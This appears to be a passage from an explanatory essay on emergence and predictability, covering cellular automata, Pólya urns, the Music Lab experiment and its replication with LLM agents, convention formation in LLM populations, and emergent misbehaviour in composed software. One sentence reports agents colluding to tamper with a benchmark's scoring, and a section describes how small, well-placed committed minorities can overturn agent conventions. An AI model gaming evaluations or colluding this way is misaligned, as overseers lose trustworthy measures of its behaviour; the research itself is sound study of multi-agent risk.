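A firm proof about what will *ever* happen builds on Turing's result, which von Neumann cited, that no method can tell, for every computer program, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose such a method, *H*, existed. Someone could then write a program *C* that applies *H* to *C* itself and does the opposite of what *H* predicts, running for ever if *H* predicts that *C* will halt and halting if *H* predicts that *C* will run for ever. *H* would then be wrong about *C*, so no such method exists.

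Conway proved that the Game of Life can imitate any computer. Streams of gliders act as signals, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. To swap the 1s and 0s in a signal, a builder aims a steady stream from a glider gun across it. Gliders that meet at right angles can destroy each other, so a glider from the gun gets through only where the signal has a gap. Other arrangements perform the remaining logical operations, and on an infinite grid builders can connect them into a computer with unlimited memory.

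Turing's result then carries over to Life:

1. Translate any program into a starting pattern that carries it out.
2. Add a device that produces a marker, a pattern that the machinery never makes otherwise, if the program halts.
3. Ask whether the marker will ever appear.

No general method can decide whether a given pattern will ever appear in the Game of Life. Such a method could also be used to decide whether any given program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible. Problems that no general method can decide are called undecidable, and another example is whether a starting pattern will eventually die out.

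People have settled some cases, including the R-pentomino. In general, if the marker does appear, anyone who runs the pattern for long enough will see it, but there is no general rule for when to stop watching and conclude that it never will.

It also matters that the grid is infinite. A finite grid of *n* cells has only 2^*n* possible states, so its history must start to repeat within 2^*n* steps, and running it for that long shows all of its behaviour. This is often impractical, since even a 10-by-10 grid has about 10³⁰ states, and Wolfram notes that in general the finite problem presumably has no fast solution either.

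With a deadline, by contrast, anyone can get the answer by running the system until the deadline. A version of Turing's argument shows that no general method is reliably much quicker. Suppose that *H* could always tell, in well under *T* steps, whether a program halts within *T* steps. *C* could then run *H* on its own code and still have enough steps left to do the opposite of what *H* predicts, so *H* would be wrong again. This proves a form of irreducibility, but only for methods meant to work for every program.

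### Predicting the outline without the detail

The general outcome may be easy to forecast even when the details can be found only by a full run. Bedau describes two small changes to the rule of the Game of Life. If an on cell needs exactly three on neighbours to survive, every starting pattern quickly shrinks to at most a few still or blinking remnants. If birth and survival both require exactly two, almost every starting pattern grows into a random, ever-changing mess that spreads across the grid. After a little experience with either rule, anyone can predict the type of outcome, but finding exactly which cells end up on still requires a run.

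People discovered those regularities by watching. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for coarse forecasts that follow exactly from the rule. They studied the 256 simplest automata, in which the cells form a row and each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and chose a translation *P* that turns each block into a single coarse cell, throwing away some of the detail. If *f* is the original rule, they then searched for a coarse rule *g* such that

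*P*(*f*^*N*(*a*)) = *g*(*P*(*a*))

for every starting row *a*. On the left, someone runs the original rule for *N* steps and then discards the detail. On the right, they discard the detail first and run the coarse rule once. If the two always agree, a forecaster who cares only about the coarse picture can forget the original cells.

Coarse-graining can make a system predictable even when its detailed patterns look random, as they do in the cellular automaton Rule 146. Under this rule, a cell is on at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. Israeli and Goldenfeld treated each group of three cells as one coarse cell, which counted as on only if all three were on. The coarse cells follow a trivial rule, under which a cell is on at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are on.

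Readers can check this by hand. Under rule 146, three adjacent cells can all be on only if the five cells centred on them were all on one step earlier. A solid stretch of on cells therefore loses one cell at each end at every step. A stretch of 99 will be gone after 50 steps, whatever the cells around it do. A small change elsewhere can alter the fine pattern without limit, but it does not affect this forecast.

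The pair found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 automata. They suspected that they failed on the other 16 because of limited computing power, but did not know whether there was a deeper reason. The total of 240 overstates the success, because the coarse rules vary greatly in how much they simplify. For rule 110, which can imitate any computer, one version only reduces 64 possible blocks to 63. Another relies on rule 110 never producing the sequence off-on-off-on-off, which lets a forecaster predict that this sequence will be absent after the first step. That prediction is correct even though the system's long-run behaviour is undecidable, but it has little practical use.

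Other cases are more useful. Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced pairs of cells to three coarse states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. They also reduced a 14-state automaton that can simulate any other to a four-state version that tracks three kinds of lasting structure. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney later used mutual information, which measures how much one description reveals about another, to relate coarse-grainings to emergent structure.

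Whether these are examples of *irreducible* systems with predictable outlines depends on the definition. Israeli and Goldenfeld treat irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability, so rule 110 qualifies. Nobody had proved that it meets Zwirn's stricter definition. Either way, irreducible detail does not in principle prevent coarse prediction. Israeli and Goldenfeld show this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* with a contrived example, in which each cell has a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows an easy rule. The letters and digits never affect each other, so anyone who ignores the letters can predict the digits, although the whole system is as hard to predict as rule 110.

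### What carries over to groups of AI agents

Cellular automata are unusually well suited to simulation because their rules are exact and nothing comes in from outside. For a group of AI agents, *D* would have to describe the agents, the people they deal with and the setting they work in. Because software is easy to copy, developers can run the actual agents instead of a model of them, but they cannot copy the people the agents deal with.

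Outside influences also make behaviour hard to predict. They include every message, web page and price that reaches the agents, and every random choice if the agents choose their words partly at random. Bedau's definition takes the whole sequence of influences as given, but a real forecaster learns it only as events happen. A behaviour can therefore be derivable by simulation in Bedau's sense even though nobody could have run the right simulation beforehand. The best available substitute is to run many simulations with invented influences and see how often the behaviour occurs.

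Physicists know the laws that govern water, but in 2023, to Zwirn's knowledge, they still could not calculate many of its properties from its atoms. For life and consciousness, Zwirn thinks that people know virtually nothing about the rules they would have to simulate. A group of AI agents combines both situations. The software is available to run, although running it may take nearly as many resources as the real deployment, and nobody has an exact rule for how the people involved behave.

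Undecidability probably matters less here than the difficulty of running the system accurately. Given unlimited memory and time, agents that can write code, run it and store the results could carry out any program. No general method could then decide whether an arbitrary group of them will ever do a particular harmful thing. But people who deploy agents usually want to know what the agents will do in the next week or year.

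Coarse prediction is more promising, although the method that worked for automata can't be applied directly to agents. With blocks of three cells, there are only 512 combinations of three adjacent blocks, so a computer can check that a coarse rule works for all of them. Nobody can list every situation that a group of agents might meet, so a coarse rule for agents could be checked only on a sample and might fail outside it.

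A simple model may still be useful. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, gives the example of Thomas Schelling's models of segregated neighbourhoods. These models leave out almost everything about real neighbourhoods except people's awareness of their neighbours' social class and their preference for neighbours of their own class. These two factors are enough to produce segregation, and researchers can test whether real people have this awareness.

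The variants of Life suggest where such a model could go wrong. Under either of Bedau's altered rules, almost every starting pattern leads to the same type of outcome, but a small change in the rule turns collapse into endless growth. If a simulation of AI agents slightly misrepresents how they respond to one another, it may predict the wrong type of outcome, and running it from more starting conditions will not reveal the mistake.

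## How feedback between agents makes identical systems end differently

The Game of Life has no randomness, so every run of the R-pentomino ends the same way. But two groups of people or AI agents can start in the same state, under the same rules, and settle on different outcomes, because chance affects the first few choices and later choices depend on earlier ones. This dependence is a form of feedback, in which a system's past output influences its later behaviour. When feedback favours whatever is already ahead, social scientists call it cumulative advantage.

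### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and a blue, so the next ball is twice as likely to be red as blue.

The probability of drawing red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. Red, blue, red also comes to 1/12, and so does blue, red, red. Only the number of reds matters, not their order. Any particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has probability

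*k*!(*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. After 99 draws, for example, the number of reds drawn could be anything from 0 to 99, and each of those 100 totals has a probability of exactly 1%.

The share of red balls still settles down in each run, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. Adding one ball to a thousand changes the share by at most a tenth of a percentage point. On average it does not change the share, because if the share is *x*, the next ball is red with probability *x*. The share therefore has no tendency to return to one half, and a run that has reached 80% red after many draws will probably stay near 80%. Over many runs, the final shares are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

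Starting with more balls makes the early draws matter less. If the urn starts with *a* balls of each colour, the standard deviation of the final share is

*σ* = 1 / (2√(2*a* + 1))

| | One of each | Ten of each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the final red share | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Range that contains the middle 90% of runs | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| Chance that the first colour drawn ends in the majority | 75% | 59% |

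The urn's mechanism is simple, and the mathematics gives the exact distribution of outcomes. But nobody can predict before the first draw whether a particular urn will end up 10% red or 90% red. Studying the balls more closely would not help, because nothing about them determines the outcome. The forecast improves once the draws begin. If an urn that started with one ball of each colour now holds 60 reds and 40 blues, it will probably end up between 50% and 70% red.

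A single run can also mislead people about what caused its outcome. The draws from a one-and-one urn have exactly the same statistics as tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand. An observer who sees 80% red therefore cannot tell whether something favoured red all along or red came up more often early on by chance. Restarting several times can reveal the difference, because the same biased coin will come out near 80% red each time, while the urn's share of red will vary from run to run.

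### How this differs from chaos

Two runs of a chaotic system that start in exactly the same state and receive the same influences have the same history, so better measurement helps at least a little. Two identical urns, however, can diverge at the first draw, because the information a forecaster lacks arises only as the run proceeds and is not in the starting state.

The weather and the urn also differ in which forecasts are hard. Tomorrow's weather is easier to forecast than next month's. After many draws from an urn, the next draw may still be very uncertain, but the share a million draws later is easy to predict. Later draws also have less influence on the share. The tenth ball added can move it by several percentage points, but the thousandth can move it by less than a tenth of a point. An intervention therefore has more effect on the outcome if it comes early.

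### Music Lab

A real market runs only once, so people usually cannot rerun it to find out whether a hit song was good or lucky. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) made this possible by running several copies of a market at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose which songs to play, rated each song they played from one to five stars, and could then download it.

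The experimenters assigned some participants to an independent condition, in which they saw only the names of songs and bands. They randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the worlds listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

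Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 if a single song has nearly all of them. For unpredictability, they took each song's share *p* of the downloads in worlds *j* and *k* and averaged the difference

|*p*ⱼ − *p*ₖ|

over all 28 pairs of worlds, then over all 48 songs. For comparison, they split the independent participants at random into two halves, 1,000 times over, and measured the same difference between the halves.

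In both experiments, success was spread more unequally among songs in all eight influence worlds than in the independent one, and a song's success varied more between influence worlds than between the independent halves. Both effects were larger when the songs were listed in order of popularity. Appeal still affected success, because the songs that did best in the independent condition never did very badly in the influence worlds, and the worst never did extremely well. Almost any other result was possible.

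Salganik and colleagues concluded that this unpredictability is "inherent to the process" and that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it. They suggested that this is why experts fail to pick hits. They also noted that the more people know about each other's choices, the more their tastes seem to agree, so success looks predictable in retrospect. An urn's outcome also looks predictable in retrospect to someone who has observed only that urn.

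The listeners differed from the urn in having tastes of their own, and a small change to the model shows what difference that makes. Suppose each person copies a randomly chosen earlier download with probability *w*, and otherwise follows personal taste, which selects a certain song with probability *q*. If the song's current share is *x*, it gets the next download with probability

*wx* + (1 − *w*)*q*

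An item has a share *x* of the downloads so far, and would be expected to have a share *q* if nobody copied. When *x* is above *q*, the chance that the next download is of that item is less than *x*, so its share tends to drift back towards *q*. A lucky lead eventually disappears, but this can take a very long time, because the expected gap between *x* and *q* shrinks in proportion to *N*^−(1−*w*), where *N* is the number of downloads so far and *w* is the fraction of the time people copy. If people copy half the time, a tenfold increase in downloads removes about two thirds of the gap. If they copy 90% of the time, the same increase removes only about a fifth.

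In a follow-up experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts (2008, *Leading the Herd Astray*) inverted the songs' true popularity and showed the false ranking to new participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered their popularity.

### The same experiment with language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated Music Lab with 168,480 AI agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026). They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and several small Gemma models, and used only one model in each world. The 48 songs were new, so they could not have been in any model's training data, and the agents read titles and lyrics instead of listening. Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite music genres.

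Each agent saw all 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent began. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen influence worlds of 720 agents each. Eight of these were "weak influence" worlds, which listed the titles in random order with their counts. The other eight were "strong influence" worlds, which also showed the counts but listed the most recommended songs first.

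Showing the counts made outcomes less predictable for every model. Under strong influence, the unpredictability score averaged 0.0239 over the 13 models, against 0.0028 for independent agents. Multiplying these scores by 24, half the number of songs, gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to different songs to make one world's chart match another's. That share was 57% under strong influence and 7% without it. The agents, songs and instructions were of the same kind in every world, so most of the difference between worlds under strong influence came from the order of chance events.

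Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with the original human data. They separated "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, from the others:

| | Humans | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in Gini coefficient, weak influence | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Rise in Gini coefficient, strong influence | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with independent popularity, weak influence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
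| Correlation with independent popularity, strong influence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

They concluded that language models are generally far more susceptible to herding than people. That is clearly true of the models without reasoning, which were also more than twice as unpredictable as people. It is less clear for the reasoning models, which did about as well as people or better on the measures in the table. Under strong influence, three of the five reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people, but under weak influence all 13 models were less predictable than people.

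Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the models' charts strayed from independent judgement about nine times as far as the human charts under weak influence, and four times as far under strong influence. These ratios may overstate the difference between models and people, because the measure gives great weight to songs that become hits after getting almost no independent support. The models' independent choices were already much more concentrated than people's, with a Gini coefficient of 0.45 against 0.19, so they probably left more songs with almost no support. The unpredictability scores do not have this problem and show a smaller gap.

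Early choices had a large effect in some worlds. Under strong influence, later agents running Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, essentially reproduced whatever ranking the first 30 had happened to produce. Song shares among the first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with shares among all later agents. The correlation with independent popularity was only 0.118.

Human charts tended to correct themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half and found that later choices agreed better with independent popularity than earlier ones in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Under weak influence, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. For the models, agreement rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. The models' charts might still recover eventually, because under the copying model above, a population that copies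 90% of the time corrects itself so slowly that 720 agents might not be enough to reveal it.

The comparison with people is also rough, because people listened to music, chose how many songs to play and decided what to download, whereas the models read lyrics, had to choose exactly four songs and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues therefore call the human data a qualitative benchmark. The comparisons between models are firmer. Models that scored higher on a general capability index strayed less from the choices they made independently and were more predictable, so newer models may herd less on simple tasks like this one.

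The main result also held after two changes to the set-up. Making the models' word choices less random did not reduce herding. Letting agents pick 12 songs instead of four lowered average unpredictability under strong influence only slightly, from 0.0239 to 0.0201.

### When everyone ends up agreeing

In the Pólya urn, a colour with 60% of the balls has a 60% chance of gaining the next one. If a leading option attracts *more* than its current share, the system behaves differently. Suppose the chance of red is

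*x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²)

Suppose balls are added one at a time to an urn of red and blue balls, and the chance of adding each colour is proportional to the square of its current share. If 60% of the balls are red, the next ball has a 69% chance of being red, so leads tend to grow until nearly all the balls are one colour. We can predict that one colour will dominate, but from an even start each colour is equally likely to do so.

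Conventions can form in a similar way. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of AI agents played a "naming game". At each step, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents could see their own last five interactions, but their instructions described a two-player game and never mentioned a group. Each group used one of four models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

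Groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from agreed on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. With Llama 3, groups of 200 and groups choosing from the whole alphabet also reached agreement. This agreement resulted from many pairs trying to match, though no agent had any incentive to make the whole group agree.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when single agents showed no clear preference. In one test the only options were Q and M. Llama 3 agents with no history chose M 48.7% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, yet M won in all 40 groups. M also won in all 40 groups with Llama 3.1 and in 36 out of 40 with Llama 2.

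Llama 3.1's responses show how this can happen. Its agents nearly always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, which treats the two letters alike. But their responses after two mismatches favoured M. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, chose Q only 45% of the time, when equal treatment of the letters would have made it 85%. By the third interaction, the overall chance of an agent choosing M was 56%, and each extra M made later agents more likely to match on M.

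Single agents therefore showed no bias when they had no history, but testing one with the right invented histories would have revealed the asymmetry. To predict the winner, a tester would also have needed to know how often each history occurs in a real group. Flint Ashery and colleagues note that someone who predicted the winner from Llama 3.1's second-round choices alone would have picked Q.

The evidence of collective bias is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. M won in 26 of its 40 groups, and 40 tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The Claude groups may have resembled the squared urn, in which agreement is certain but the winner is unpredictable. With the Llama 3 models, anyone who had watched a few groups could predict the winner because of the collective bias.

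Outcomes can also become more predictable as groups grow, because chance events tend to average out. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that simulated groups above a critical size follow equations with no randomness. However, larger groups may depend less on the model's own preferences. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the pull of the majority stayed the same or increased slightly, while the model's own bias tended to weaken.

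A forecast based on how past groups behaved can fail if the pattern of contacts between agents changes. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated groups of up to 100,000 agents, using choice probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from four models. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs regardless of the network. GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he" was one of the exceptions. When any agent could meet any other, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with more. When each agent had only four fixed contacts, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. Chance does not explain the reversal, because it became more reliable in larger groups.

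Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that such agreement is spontaneous. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, most of which identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. The models may therefore have been reproducing the research literature in their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the game appeared to each model to involve a single partner. If every pair had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed.

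Barrie and Törnberg's objection is a good reason not to treat these groups as evidence about how human conventions form. It is a weaker objection to the result about bias, because knowing the theory of coordination games gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q. Whether a habit came from the training data also matters little for predicting what AI agents will do, since deployed agents are shaped by their training too.

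### How few agents can overturn a convention

A convention may be stable when left alone and still be easy to overturn. Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on one letter and then added a committed minority, meaning agents that always play the other letter whatever happens. They looked for the smallest number that could convert everyone else. M is the stronger letter here and Q the weaker:

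| Model | Group size | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure. Claude groups needed the same number of committed agents to change convention in either direction, which fits the doubtful evidence that Claude favoured M. At the other extreme, Llama 2 groups needed 67%, a majority. Experiments with people have supported a threshold of about 25%.

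These percentages are rough because each agent in a group of 24 counts for about four percentage points, and the experimenters ran each test only ten times, or three times for Llama 3. They also gave the Llama 3 agents a shorter memory than the others, so the differences between models are not entirely due to the models. The difference between the two letters within a model is better evidence. It means that a group's robustness depends on which convention it currently holds, so any single figure for robustness has to specify the convention.

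The committed agents' positions in the network also matter. In Passaro and colleagues' most uneven network, a few agents had far more contacts than the rest. The median minority needed to overturn a convention was 3% if its members held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they held the least-connected positions. An attacker who knows the network may therefore need far fewer agents than a test with randomly placed agents would suggest.

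### Predicting the average from single agents

Feedback does not prevent people from predicting a group's typical behaviour from its members. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. They first questioned single agents 200 times for each combination of *m* sharing contacts out of *k*, which gave the probability *f*(*m*, *k*) that an agent shares when asked once. Agents that decline get another chance whenever *m* rises, so the probability that an agent has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

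*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

For example, if the chances of sharing at one, two and three sharing contacts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability that the agent will have shared by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Using these probabilities, Baumann and Starnini predicted the average size of the cascades and how many initial sharers it took to set off a large one. The predictions closely matched the averages of 100 full runs for each setting, but differed slightly for two of the four posts.

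The predictions succeeded only because they used measurements of the agents taken in the right context. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Treating both cases as "20% of contacts" gave poor predictions. On a sparse network, this shortcut failed to predict a cascade in which a post about gun rights spread from under 2% of the agents to about 73%.

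Baumann and Starnini acknowledge limits to this good match. Their agents had no memory and knew only the post and the two numbers, so the measurements captured everything that could affect a decision. The study also used only one small model, Mistral 7B. Even so, it shows that people can sometimes forecast a group's average behaviour without running the group. Like the formula for the urn, such a forecast describes many runs rather than any single one. Near the point where large cascades begin, an average reach of half the group could mean that half the runs died out and the rest reached almost everyone.

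### From experiments to deployed agents

Most agents in these experiments had little reason to do anything but follow others. The naming game rewarded them only for matching, and Baumann and Starnini told theirs to maximise engagement on social media. By contrast, a purchasing agent that has to find the lowest price has a reason to ignore what other agents buy. Flint Ashery and colleagues also found biased agreement with two other versions of their instructions, but both versions kept the same rewards. The mechanism may well appear in deployed systems, but these experiments cannot show how strong it would be there.

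Every group also ran on a single model, so all its members shared the same biases. If one Llama agent slightly favours M after two mismatches, they all do, and the bias adds up across the group instead of averaging out. A mixture of models might cancel some of these biases. Hashemi and colleagues gave their agents different personas but did not test groups that mixed models. The experiments are much closer to a company running thousands of copies of one model than to an open market where agents from many developers interact.

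The agents learned about each other only through counts or their own past games, but deployed agents can also exchange arguments and files. Passaro and colleagues mention a July 2026 case in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while coordinating to tamper with a benchmark's scoring. Arguments could spread an early mistake faster than counts do, or they could expose it.

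A system's designer can often choose whether agents see a running count. In the repetition of Music Lab, hiding the counts removed most of the variation between worlds. But it also hides the information earlier agents had, and copying them makes sense when they had more of it. Making agents harder to sway has a similar drawback. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, in which changes that helped a model resist mistaken peers generally made it less likely to accept correct ones.

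## Why safe components do not guarantee a safe system

Engineers usually test components before joining them, and hope that what they learned about the parts will hold for the whole. Composition refers to both joining the parts and making this inference. The inference failed for the Llama 3 groups, which always settled on the letter M even though single agents with no history had no preference between M and Q. According to Rushby, it can fail even when every component meets its specification, mainly because people overlook an interaction or a requirement.

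### Interactions that nobody anticipated

Suppose engineers have verified that components A and B together have property *P*, and that A and C together have property *Q*. Rushby writes this as

A‖B ⊢ *P*  and  A‖C ⊢ *Q*

where ‖ means "running together with" and ⊢ means "guarantees". It does not follow that *P* still holds when all three run together. It may be that

A‖B‖C ⊬ *P*

For example, let A be a server that handles one request per second, in order of arrival. Client B sends one request every ten seconds, and *P* is that B always gets its answer within two seconds. Client C sends three requests at once every minute, and *Q* is that C gets all its answers within five seconds. The server answers B in one second when only B is connected, and answers all three of C's requests in three seconds when only C is connected. If both are connected, B's request may arrive just after C's three and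 take four seconds. *P* then fails, although the server and both clients behave as before and *Q* still holds.

The proof about A and B was valid, but it depended on an unstated premise that nothing else would use the server. Rushby also calls these failures "overlooked assumptions". C can also disturb A and B by breaking down. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

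The damage can be much worse if the clients react to the delay. LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a failure in early versions of Sun's Network File System, which let many computers use files on one server. A client that got no reply within a fixed time sent its request again, and the server could not recognise duplicates. Once the load exceeded the server's capacity, even briefly, requests timed out and clients resent them. The server spent time on the duplicates, so the queue grew. The load doubled and then tripled, until the server was doing almost no useful work and could not recover. Resending unanswered requests and handling requests in order are both sensible rules. The designers fixed the problem by making clients double their waiting time after each failure.

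### Requirements that nobody stated

A system can also pass every check and still fail, because nobody checked for a property it needed. Suppose driverless cars always give way to a car on their right, and engineers have proved that cars following this rule never collide at a crossroads. If four cars arrive at the same moment, one from each direction, each has a car on its right, so all four wait for ever.

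The engineers forgot to require that some car eventually goes. Rushby thinks such omissions are likely because the missing property may have to be described in terms that do not apply to individual components. "Deadlock" describes the four cars together, while each car on its own is waiting correctly. If the engineers had written down the requirement and tried to prove it, they would have found the failure immediately.

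Even a requirement that everyone knows about can be hard to divide among components. For example, the concept of a collision doesn't apply to a car's brakes, steering or accelerator individually. Rushby discusses a proposal by Black and Koopman to give each component a local goal, so that the local goals together amount to "no collision". The proposal includes an unknown element, *X*, to cover whatever the local goals leave out, and engineers then try to make *X* as small as possible. Rushby suspects this underestimates how much happens when components interact. In the crossroads example, *X* would have to include a way to break a four-way tie, and nobody would add one without first imagining the tie.

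Rushby attributes both kinds of failure to ignorance of the requirements, of what each component can do, or of how the components interact. Engineers can make some of this ignorance harmless. For example, if the server reserves time for B that C cannot use, *P* holds again no matter what C does. Engineers can also monitor components and shut down any that violate an assumption. But separating software does not stop components from affecting each other physically. Rushby's example is Concorde, where debris from a burst tyre could reach a fuel tank.

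Rushby expects widespread emergent misbehaviour, but a later version of the slides, *On Emergent Misbehavior And How MILS Could Help* (Rushby, 2013), reports that safety-critical code in aircraft and spacecraft doubles every two years while the accident rate does not. Aviation has unusually strict certification, so this is better evidence that people can manage the problem than that they usually do.

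### Mogul's account of emergent misbehaviour

Several of Rushby's examples come from the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul. In his 2006 paper *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul warned that unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex, interconnected and widely distributed. He used Dyson's definition of emergence and proposed lists of the forms misbehaviour takes and of its typical causes.

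The forms include thrashing, in which a system spends its time on overhead instead of useful work, and livelock, in which components keep responding to one another without making progress. *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2015) also cites Mogul for unwanted synchronisation and oscillation. Gomez (2009) and other students on a Brown University course reported in *11/3 Reviews* that the causes include massive scale, decentralised control, misconfiguration, unexpected loads and components that do not compose. One student complained that this list mixes errors with design goals, since people make systems large and decentralised on purpose. The complaint is fair, but it also means that engineers cannot remove some of the causes without giving up what they wanted.

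Router synchronisation is one of Mogul's cases. Routers direct traffic through a network, and they periodically send each other updates about the routes they know. If they start at random times, one would expect their updates to stay spread out. LibreTexts explains, using workstations that broadcast at fixed intervals, why they may not:

1. Each machine sends a message, then sets a timer for a fixed interval, and sends again when the time is up.
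2. A message that arrives while the timer is running has no effect on it.
3. If two machines happen to send at the same time, each has to deal with the other's message before it can reset its timer. Both start their next cycle slightly late, so they send together again.
4. Their cycle is now slightly longer than everyone else's. They therefore drift relative to the other machines until they overlap with a third, which joins them.

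If each incoming message takes *d* seconds to handle, a cluster of *k* machines drifts by (*k* − 1)*d* seconds per cycle. With a five-minute cycle and a *d* of 0.1 seconds, a cluster of two needs about 3,000 cycles, or ten days, to drift past every other machine. A cluster of 11 drifts by one second per cycle and needs only about 25 hours. The process therefore speeds up as the cluster grows.

In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, Floyd and Jacobson (1994) used simulations and mathematical analysis to study how these messages synchronise. They found a sharp threshold in the number of routers, at which adding one more generally turns completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic. A test with one router too few could therefore show no problem. They concluded that synchronisation is likely unless engineers actively prevent it, for example by adding randomness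 to the timing. This fits Mogul's point that emergent misbehaviour, unlike chaos, can be a steady state that a system reaches from a wide range of inputs.

The other case is Ethernet capture. The original Ethernet put all its computers on one cable. If two send at once, the messages collide, and each computer waits for a random number of time slots before trying again. The number comes from a range that doubles with each further collision and shrinks back after a success.

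Suppose two busy computers collide and each picks a wait of 0 or 1 slots. The first picks 0, the second picks 1, and the first sends its message. When the first tries to send another, they collide again. The first again picks 0 or 1, but the second is now on its second collision and has to pick from 0 to 3. The first picks the shorter wait with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 1/8; otherwise they tie and collide again. If the first wins again, its chance at the next collision is 13/16, against 1/16 for the second. As with the Pólya urn, an early lead makes further success more likely, so a rule meant to share the cable fairly can let one computer keep it for long periods.

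Mogul had probably seen the capture effect without recognising it. In 1988 he and two colleagues published measurements from up to 24 computers on one cable, and noted that with three computers, one would often keep giving way to the other two. Ramakrishnan and Yang identified the effect six years later. In *Retrospective on "Measured Capacity of an Ethernet"*, Mogul and Kantarjiev (2019) admit that the 1988 team "completely failed to understand" the mechanism, and that understanding it would have saved their employer, Digital Equipment, the cost of redesigning a chip. Ramakrishnan (2005) recalls in *TCP Local Area Normal behaviour* that the company built a remedy into later chips. The 1988 team had tested the whole system and even measured its unfairness, but they did not investigate why it was high.

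### Are these just design bugs?

Many of the Brown students were unconvinced that emergent misbehaviour is anything special. One of them, James Tavares, thought "that's a bad design; someone should fix that bug" about many of Mogul's examples. Gomez argued that ants and drivers act without seeing the whole system, while software has an architect who generally sees it. In Gomez's view, an architect who fails to predict the software's behaviour has simply built a buggy system.

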